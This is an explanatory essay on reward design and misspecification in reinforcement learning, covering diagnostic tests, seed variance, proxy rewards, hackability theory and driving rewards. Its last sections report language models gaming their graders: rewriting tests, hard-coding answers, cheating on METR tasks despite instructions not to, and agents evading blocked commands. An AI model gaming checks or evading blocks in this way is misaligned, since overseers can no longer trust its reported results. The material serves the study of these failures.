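In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained agents on a trading problem that mathematicians had already solved. A broker takes orders from a trader with inside knowledge of where the price is heading and from clients without it. These orders leave the broker with an inventory, which it can reduce by trading in the open market. Trading fast is expensive, but trading slowly leaves the broker exposed to price changes. The best trading speed is a weighted sum of five quantities, including the broker's inventory and the current flow of client orders, with weights that change over time.

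The broker tries to maximize its final cash plus the market value of its inventory, minus the square of that inventory. Wong and Campajola split this total into a reward for each of 5,000 steps, leaving out the gains and losses from unpredictable price changes, which average zero whatever the broker does. This makes the rewards less noisy, and their expected sum still differs from the expected total only by a constant.

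They checked the step-by-step accounting behind this reward to the precision of computer arithmetic. They also compared the original formula, which assumes continuous trading, with the exact best action for trading in steps. On a scale of trading speeds from −100 to 100, the two typically differed by 0.017 with 1,000 steps and by 0.003 with 5,000. An error in the reward was therefore unlikely to explain a large failure.

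The agents used PPO, with five training runs for each design. Without random client orders, a feedforward network came close to the formula: its trading speed was typically off by 5.5, which lowered its payoff by about 0.045. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, was off by 16.3. With random client orders, both networks failed.

| What the broker can observe | Policy | Average payoff | Typical error in trading speed |
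|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Formula | 0.1303 | 0 |
| Everything | PPO, feedforward | −7.06 | 20.4 |
| Everything | PPO, recurrent | −39.19 | 31.3 |
| Not the informed trader's inventory or knowledge | Formula with estimates | 0.1297 | 0.7 |
| Not the informed trader's inventory or knowledge | PPO, feedforward | −21.68 | 24.8 |
| Not the informed trader's inventory or knowledge | PPO, recurrent | −24.11 | 26.6 |

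The reference-policy test shows that the learning failed, because the formula earns 0.13 under the reward and the best PPO design earns −7.06. The paper doesn't include a broker that never trades, but a rough calculation from its settings gives such a broker a payoff of about −40. The recurrent network with full information therefore did hardly better than not trading.

To find out whether the networks could represent the right answer, Wong and Campajola trained them directly on the formula's actions. On recorded data, the feedforward network was typically off by only 2.3, and it stayed close to the formula when it controlled the market. The recurrent network was just as accurate on recorded data, but when it controlled the market, its error ranged from 12 to 340 between runs. The researchers ran this test in the market without random client orders, but those orders add only one term to the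 formula, so the feedforward network could probably represent the full answer too.

Next they tested the critic. In each of 120 situations, they simulated two trading speeds 20 units apart to find which led to the higher return. The critic's predictions ranked the better speed higher 51.7% of the time, about what chance would give. Yet its predictions distinguished situations with high future returns from those with low ones. In a related set of runs they explained 93% of the variation in returns, so a designer who had logged only that figure would have thought the critic was working well.

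The critic's failure is a plausible but unproven cause. Exploration may also have mattered, because the feedforward network that succeeded without client orders began training with random variation of about 20 in its trading speed, while the networks that failed with client orders began with about 1.

Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, did not reliably help. The potential was the exact optimal value of each state, as in Müller and Kudenko's grid, so the agent did not have to look ahead. The mean payoff rose by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of the five runs improved. Shaping also made the rewards about 75% more variable from step to step.

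Finally, they halved the cost of trading, kept the old formula fixed and let PPO learn a correction to it. At the new cost, the old formula earned 0.2963, and the correct formula would have earned 0.5301. The learned correction raised the payoff to 0.3015, which closed 2.22% of the gap. This gain was tiny, but all five runs improved. When the cost stayed the same or rose by half, the correction made no reliable difference.

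### Further tests, in order

The reference-policy test says which side the problem is on, and the tests below help to narrow it down. The cheapest ones come first.

| Test | Result that points to the reward | Result that points to the learning |
|---|---|---|
| Log each part of the reward separately | One part improves while the part that people care about gets worse | No part improves |
| Plot the evaluation measure beside the reward | The reward rises and the measure falls | Both stay flat, or both rise and then fall |
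| Change the scale alone | None | The results change |
| Set penalties to zero and raise them in steps | The agent succeeds at first, then switches to worse behaviour with a higher return | The agent fails even without penalties, or switches to behaviour with a lower return |
| Start from a competent policy | The return rises while the behaviour gets worse | The behaviour stays good, or the return falls |
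| Repeat with many seeds | Nearly every run ends in the same bad behaviour | Some runs succeed and others fail |

Logging each part of the reward separately can show why an agent scores badly. An agent with a total reward of −5 may have earned 20 for progress and lost 25 in penalties, or earned nothing and lost 5. The first agent can do the task but loses too much to penalties, while the second has probably learned to avoid penalties by doing little. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes a stronger test, in which the designer removes one part at a time and observes how the learned behaviour changes.

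**Plotting the evaluation measure can help show whether the reward is at fault.** Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It advises checking the parts of the reward first in such cases. The plot can also show that a wrong weight is harmless. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes agents that were trained on deliberately flawed rewards and judged by the true one. In a traffic simulation, too small a penalty for changing lanes made the true reward drop, but too small a penalty for acceleration did not.

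The evaluation needs enough data. In one of Verma's comparisons, the ranking changed when the number of test samples rose from 36 to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500.

If **changing the scale** of the rewards clearly changes the results, the cause is the learning, as in the scale sweep described earlier, provided that the designer also rescales entropy bonuses and similar terms. When Wong and Campajola multiplied the rewards by 100, the average payoff fell from −5.75 to −34.99, and it fell in every run. If the results stay the same, the designer learns little, because the learning may be failing for another reason.

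**Raising the penalties in steps** lets the policy from the last successful step serve as the reference for the next one. In the one-asset market, an agent trained with a weight of 0.05 should hold half of the account in the asset. Suppose an agent trained with a weight of 0.08 holds nothing. The earlier policy would still return 0.025 − 0.02 = 0.005 a day, or 1.25 over the year, so the new agent has failed to learn. If the agent fails even with no penalties, the rest of the reward could still be at fault, and the reference-policy test can show whether it is.

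**One test is to start training from a competent policy.** If the agent abandons its good behavior, the reward may be at fault, as it was for the simulated pedestrians that stopped walking after they had learned to reach their goals. If the agent keeps behaving well from a good start but fails from scratch, it probably explores too little. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) lists leaving out exploration and choosing a poor exploration rate as common mistakes. An untrained critic can also ruin a good policy in the first few updates, so Wong and Campajola trained only the critic for the first 100 updates.

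### How many runs a comparison needs

Runs with the same reward and settings but different random seeds can produce very different results. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and soft actor-critic 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of the results late in training averaged about 13 points for PPO and 8.5 for soft actor-critic.

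From such figures, a designer can estimate how many runs a comparison needs. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and d the true difference between two rewards, both in terms of the evaluation measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each reward needs about

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{d^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

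runs.

| True difference | Runs per reward, PPO | Runs per reward, soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 7 | 3 |
| 10 points | 28 | 11 |
| 5 points | 110 | 45 |

With five runs per reward, a common number in published studies, a PPO comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 24 points or more. The formula also underestimates how many runs are needed when the number is small, because a few runs give a poor estimate of s. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends at least 20 pilot runs to estimate the spread, and then more runs than the formula gives.

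They also show that comparing algorithms on five runs each can easily produce a false difference. They compared a program with itself, using five seeds for each side, and a standard test found a significant difference (p = 0.031). Henderson and colleagues had obtained a similar result a year earlier by splitting ten runs that differed only in their random seeds into two groups of five. The risk grows with the number of rewards compared. Comparing seven rewards in pairs takes 21 tests, so at the 5% level we should expect about one false difference on average, even if all seven work equally well.

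Averages can also hide outright failures. About 30% of Tanaka and Mahmood's PPO runs failed on a task where the agent has to swing up a pendulum. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore suggest plotting the curve of every run and highlighting a bad, a typical and a good one. With a 30% failure rate, two groups of five runs of the same agent differ by two or more failures about three times in ten. Distinguishing a 30% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 60 runs per reward.

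Few developers can afford 100 runs of a large language model. They can still compare rewards that differ greatly, or use a smaller model, but they should not conclude much from a gap of a few points between single runs.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Most designers adjust a reward until the agent does well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same for all eight driving publications that described their reward design process. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and settings the designer used.

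Booth and colleagues measured this in a small grid world. The agent's task is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst (both, either one alone, or neither). They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger during training.

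Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking of the rewards, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Changing the step size from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a correlation of 0.11. For 107 rewards written by experts, the correlations between the rankings from four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Part of the discount factor's effect may come from the reward, because this factor can change which policy is best. The step size has no bearing on which policy is best, so its effect comes from the learning or from chance. Each result averaged only ten runs, and chance clearly played some part. One reward, which the researchers picked for its large gap, scored about 232,000 with double DQN and 107 with A2C. When they repeated the test with 30 new runs, the gap was still large but had shrunk by almost half, with averages of about 139,000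 and 15,000.

In a second study, 30 experts had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Booth and colleagues then used value iteration to find the best policy under each submitted reward, so the results didn't depend on the learning algorithm. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the intended behaviour, but only 47% did so in every layout. A designer who checks a reward on a small version of a problem should therefore check it on several.

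These errors happened mainly because experts rated how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −1 for being both. Under that reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, because a trip to the food risks many steps at −1.

Booth and colleagues also looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant had replaced a reward whose values went up to 1 with another whose values went up to 100. With double DQN, the first scored 138,092 and the second 1,031. The change of scale probably contributed to the drop, although the relative sizes of the values changed too.

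They advise defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. The first version then stays fixed as the evaluation measure, and the designer can retune the second whenever the algorithm changes.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In a method called Eureka, a model reads a description of the task and writes eight reward programs. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the reward whose agent does best, and shows the model how the value of each part of that reward changed during training. The model then writes a new set. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of the eight rewards led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

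*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots and tests 30 variations in their design. Only four variations clearly helped: using the version of the agent from when its own reward peaked during training, summarising the feedback, selecting rewards by task success, and showing the model its last four attempts. Giving the model feedback on the separate parts of the reward had no clear benefit, though logging those parts can still help a person find a fault.

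Each further round helped less, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The rewards didn't become more like the benchmark's own reward over time, and those that resembled it more didn't produce better agents. A successful search therefore doesn't show that the model has recovered the benchmark's reward.

Picking the best of several agents also selects partly for luck. If results varied as much as PPO's did in Tanaka and Mahmood's tasks, the best of eight agents trained on the same reward would score about 19 points above the average. A designer should retrain with the chosen reward on new random seeds before trusting its score.

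High-scoring agents also behaved strangely. On tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. To test whether training was to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward without any learning, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward.

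## When a reward formula misstates the goal

A misspecified reward ranks policies differently than its designer would. The harm depends on which policy the agent learns, so it helps to consider both the agent's return and how well its behavior meets the designer's goal.

| Outcome | Return | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | High | Good | At γ = 0.9, the share trader buys on Monday and keeps the share on Tuesday |
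| Reward hacking | High | Bad | In a racing game, a boat circles to collect power-ups and never finishes the race |
| Failed learning | Low | Bad | After one bad week, the greedy Q-learner waits forever |
| Useless optimum | As high as the reward allows | Harmless, but nothing gets done | Under a heavy variance penalty, a trader keeps 99% of its account in cash |

Failed learning and a useless optimum can both produce an inactive policy, and the reference-policy test can tell them apart. A useless optimum is easier to notice than reward hacking because the account hardly changes. An agent that hacks its reward keeps acting, and its learning curve rises. It may even score well on the evaluation measure if that measure has the same flaw as the reward.

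The algorithm can also change what the agent maximises when the reward itself is sound, as GRPO's normalisation did with probability forecasts.

### A proxy that works until the agent improves

Designers often reward a *proxy*, a quantity that is easier to measure than the goal. Suppose ten cars each have 3 kilometres to go. Nine are on a highway, and the agent controls the tenth, which is waiting on a ramp to join them. The designer wants a short average journey time but rewards the cars' average speed, because sensors can measure it at any moment.

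| Policy | Speed of the nine cars | Speed of the tenth car | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge clumsily | 15 m/s | 10 m/s | 14.5 m/s | 210 s |
| Merge smoothly | 25 m/s | 20 m/s | 24.5 m/s | 123 s |
| Stay on the ramp | 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 27 m/s | 190 s |

The last row counts a car that never arrives as taking 1,000 seconds. While the agent is still learning to merge, a higher average speed means shorter journeys, so average speed looks like a perfect proxy. Once the agent discovers that the other cars drive faster if it stays on the ramp, average speed rises by another 10%, but the average journey gets 54% longer. Stopping one of ten equally fast cars lowers their average speed by only a tenth, but it can lengthen the average journey without limit.

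### How rarely two rewards agree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

This definition allows a proxy to give two policies the same return even when the designer prefers one of them, as long as it never gives the less preferred policy a higher return.

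In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a plan that earns more reward than another is never worse for the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

The first proxy is safe only because the robot follows a fixed plan. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy can reverse the owner's order of preference. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time averages a value of 1.5 to the owner but a reward of only 0.5, while cleaning just the attic has a value of 1 and a reward of 1.

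Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all random policies, any two rewards either rank every policy identically or are hackable, as long as each reward gives different returns to at least some policies. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and random policies make such small changes possible. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't rule out hacking, because small changes are still possible among them. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that don't depend on earlier steps.

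By this standard, almost every change to a reward creates a hackable pair, except for scaling, potential-based shaping and other changes that preserve the whole ranking of policies. But the standard is very strict. Suppose the designer in the share example adds a fee of 0.01 for buying. At γ = 0.9, an agent that always buys and then keeps the share 37.2% of the time has a return of 0.0044 without the fee and −0.0056 with it. This policy beats waiting only when there is no fee, so the two rewards are hackable, but choosing by the wrong one lowers the return by at most 0.01.

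For a finite list of policies, a second theorem guarantees that some proxy differs from the true reward without ever ranking two policies in the opposite order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any reward that separates them ranks them either as the true reward does or in the opposite order. The paper also proves a result for simulators like the one for rewards. Over large sets of policies, an inaccurate simulator will almost always put some pair in the wrong order, even if the reward is correct.

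A hackable reward does not have to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking in a way that is closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy encounters, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true return than that policy achieves. If the correlation holds in the traffic example, staying on the ramp counts as hacking when the reference policy merges smoothly, but not when it merges clumsily.

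### Goals that no single reward can express

Some goals can't be expressed as a *Markov reward*, the kind most algorithms assume, which depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever of the four it chooses. No Markov reward makes all four of these policies earn more than every other policy.

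A smaller example, with two states and two actions, shows why. The agent should choose a different action in each state, which it can do in two ways. If both ways are optimal, each action is optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is optimal too. On the grid, the designer can solve the problem by adding the previous direction to the state, so that the reward can penalise a turn.

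Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that, for a fully known environment with finitely many states, either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a correct reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, many rewards worked in only some layouts, which shows how easily a designer can miss such differences between environments.

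Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including random mixtures of histories, and allow the discount factor to vary from step to step. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

1. The designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
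2. The preferences never go in a circle.
3. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse the preference between them.
4. Between a better and a worse outcome, some odds make a gamble exactly as good as any outcome in the middle.
5. Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount factor.

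A hard limit can break the third axiom. Suppose a designer wants to maximise profit while keeping average damage at 5 or less. Plan A earns 10 and causes damage of 6, while plan B earns 1 and causes damage of 5, so only B is acceptable. If a coin toss decides between the plan and doing nothing, the mixture with A earns 5 on average with average damage of 3, while the mixture with B earns 0.5. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the designer now prefers the one with A.

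A penalty on the variance of the return violates the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty weight is above 2, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward. Adding that reward to the state solves the problem. A trading agent rewarded with the differential Sharpe ratio similarly needs the running averages in its state.

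*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions that a designer can use to check directly whether a Markov reward can express a particular goal. The conditions cover goals with several objectives, goals that involve risk, and goals about what the agent could do as well as what it does.

### Nine flawed rewards

The two flawed traffic rewards mentioned earlier come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, published in 2022. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed rewards for the Atari game Riverraid and for simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. They mostly varied the size of the agents' neural networks.

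| Flaw | Example | Rewards tested | Cases where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing quantity | Restrictions with no political cost | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one of these, the experiment behind the traffic example, smaller networks let the cars on the ramp merge, while larger ones stopped them. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but the public would have faced strict rules before seeing many people fall ill.

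Nine rewards are too few to show which kind of flaw is worst, and the result also depends on what the researchers varied. In Riverraid, setting the penalty for jerky movement too low did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell.

Hacking occurred even when the flawed reward correlated positively with the true reward, as it did in most cases. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents at the start of training. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Depending on the task and the method, a bad policy was rated more unusual than a good one between 45% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

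Later work found a similar pattern in more settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the true reward commonly rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy. It derives a rule for when to stop training, but the designer must know roughly how different the two rewards could be. The rule stops training before any reward within that range gets worse, so it may miss further improvements in the true reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold for language models in a coding environment. Visible hacking appeared only in models that could also predict, when asked directly, what a flawed grader would accept.

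### Checking rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on self-driving cars. For nine of the publications, they could calculate the undiscounted return of a car that stays parked and of one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward formulas gave crashing a higher return than staying parked.

They also calculated, for each reward, how often a car could crash before staying parked would score higher. Suppose a successful trip returns 100, staying parked returns 0 and crashing returns −100,000. Driving then scores higher if the car completes more than 1,000 trips per crash. With trips of 10 kilometres, that is about one crash every 10,000 kilometres. All nine rewards allowed at least 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers roughly estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One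 of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.

These calculations belong to a list of eight checks:

1. Does the reward measure what the designer wants, or how the designer thinks the agent should achieve it? At least 13 of the 19 publications did the latter, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane.
2. Does the reward rank pairs of trips as people would?
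3. Does it tolerate only the risks that people would accept?
4. Do trained agents repeat an unwanted behaviour that increases their return?
5. Does the reward leave out something important, such as passengers' comfort?
6. Does it count the same outcome twice?
7. Did the designer tune it by trial and error?
8. Does the published description leave out the discount factor, the length of a time step or the rules for ending an episode?

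Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning. Only the fourth needs a trained agent, but the checks miss any behaviour that the designer doesn't think of. In the traffic example, the designer would have to imagine a car that stays on the ramp.

A realistic penalty for crashes, like other penalties, may teach an inexperienced driving agent to stay parked. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest raising the penalty gradually to its realistic value as the agent's driving improves.

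### Language models and their graders

Developers often train language models to program by rewarding them for passing automated tests. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In one version of the task, the models could also rewrite the tests, so a program could earn the full 3.5 either by solving the problem or by passing faked tests. If a model can solve a problem 20% of the time, its genuine attempts that compile earn 1.1 on average, and reliably faking the tests earns about three times as much.

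The researchers trained two models five times each. In about the first ten steps, the models often tried to rewrite the tests but failed, because their own programs couldn't pass the tests they wrote. They then turned to solving the problems properly, but the hacking later rebounded, which a designer who had stopped monitoring before then would have missed.

Most published rates of reward hacking come from tests of finished models, which receive no reward for their scores. The evaluator METR therefore treats cheating on its tests as a sign of what a model learned in training. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these the model eventually cheated in every run. It may have cheated more on the research tasks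 because it could read their whole scoring program, and those tasks may also have been harder.

On the research tasks, METR looked for suspiciously high scores, then checked every run of the affected tasks by hand. On the software tasks, another language model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. When METR compared the two methods on an older model, each missed cases that the other found, so the true rates may be higher.

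Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference on one task that METR tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack" and 95% when asked to use only methods that the designer probably intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the standard error is about 9 percentage points and these differences could easily be chance.

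Hacking rates also depend heavily on the test, so a model's rate on one test is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But *SpecBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hacked 84% of the time on Kernel-Bench, where the task is to write fast code for graphics chips.

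Newer models still cheat. According to Rogero, METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It is less clear whether stronger models generally cheat more. In two of the comparisons Rogero reviews, they did, with exceptions for one developer's models in each. In a third, stronger models cheated less. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues saw are therefore a real risk, but they don't always occur.

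Attempts to reduce hacking have had mixed results. One version of an intervention called retrospection lowered the average hacking rate on Kernel-Bench from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it on ALE-Bench, a set of long optimisation problems, from 44.1% to 64.8%. *SpecBench* found that the gap between the measured and the real score widened as agents had more steps. Rogero reports broad agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce hacking.

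A reward for style can go wrong too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. As Rogero explains, OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on answers from the resulting ones, which spread the pattern. No evaluation score fell sharply, so the problem was easy to overlook at first.

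More serious misbehaviour can also spread beyond the training tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns to cheat on tests also starts to misbehave in other ways. Fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents did not protect it. The training prompt described how to cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens after a model learns to cheat than of how often models discover cheating on their own.

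*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether training a model to follow certain values or rules would prevent reward hacking, and found that it did not. The researchers gave this character training to some versions of a 20-billion-parameter model, then trained them on programming tasks with exploitable tests. They measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheating program could pass.

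### Better rewards or tighter limits

One response is to write better rewards and test them before and during training. METR suggests repairing the scoring program whenever someone detects an exploit, instead of punishing the model. Punishment can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor doesn't notice. But repairs close only the loopholes that people have found. For example, when Qwen's developers blocked certain GitHub commands, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

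Another response is to learn the reward from people's judgements. This can capture goals that are hard to write down, but a learned reward is still a proxy for the goal. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead earned its learned reward by placing itself between the object and the camera. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and recommend checking the resulting policy before using it.

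Designers can also limit how far the agent moves from a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which maximises

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, r is its correlation with the true reward, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. The penalty weight is 0.87σ when r is 0.5 and 0.14σ when r is 0.99. A policy that scores higher on this objective than the reference policy is guaranteed to earn more true reward as well. In the traffic example, a car that stays on the ramp spends its time in states that a merging car soon leaves, so the penalty would be large.

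*Correlated Proxies* tested this penalty in experiments that included several of Pan and colleagues' simulations, and it improved the true reward in every environment. A penalty on differences in actions alone was hard to tune in some of them. But to use the first penalty, the designer needs an acceptable reference policy and a good estimate of r, and r is hard to estimate when nobody can measure the true reward. The first penalty also keeps the agent away from the best policy if that policy is very different from the reference.

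*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) combines the two approaches by using human feedback to correct a handwritten reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. But feedback helps only if people can recognise bad behaviour, which METR expects to become harder as models improve. Even now, someone who knows the task well may have to read the code closely to tell a clever optimisation from an exploit.
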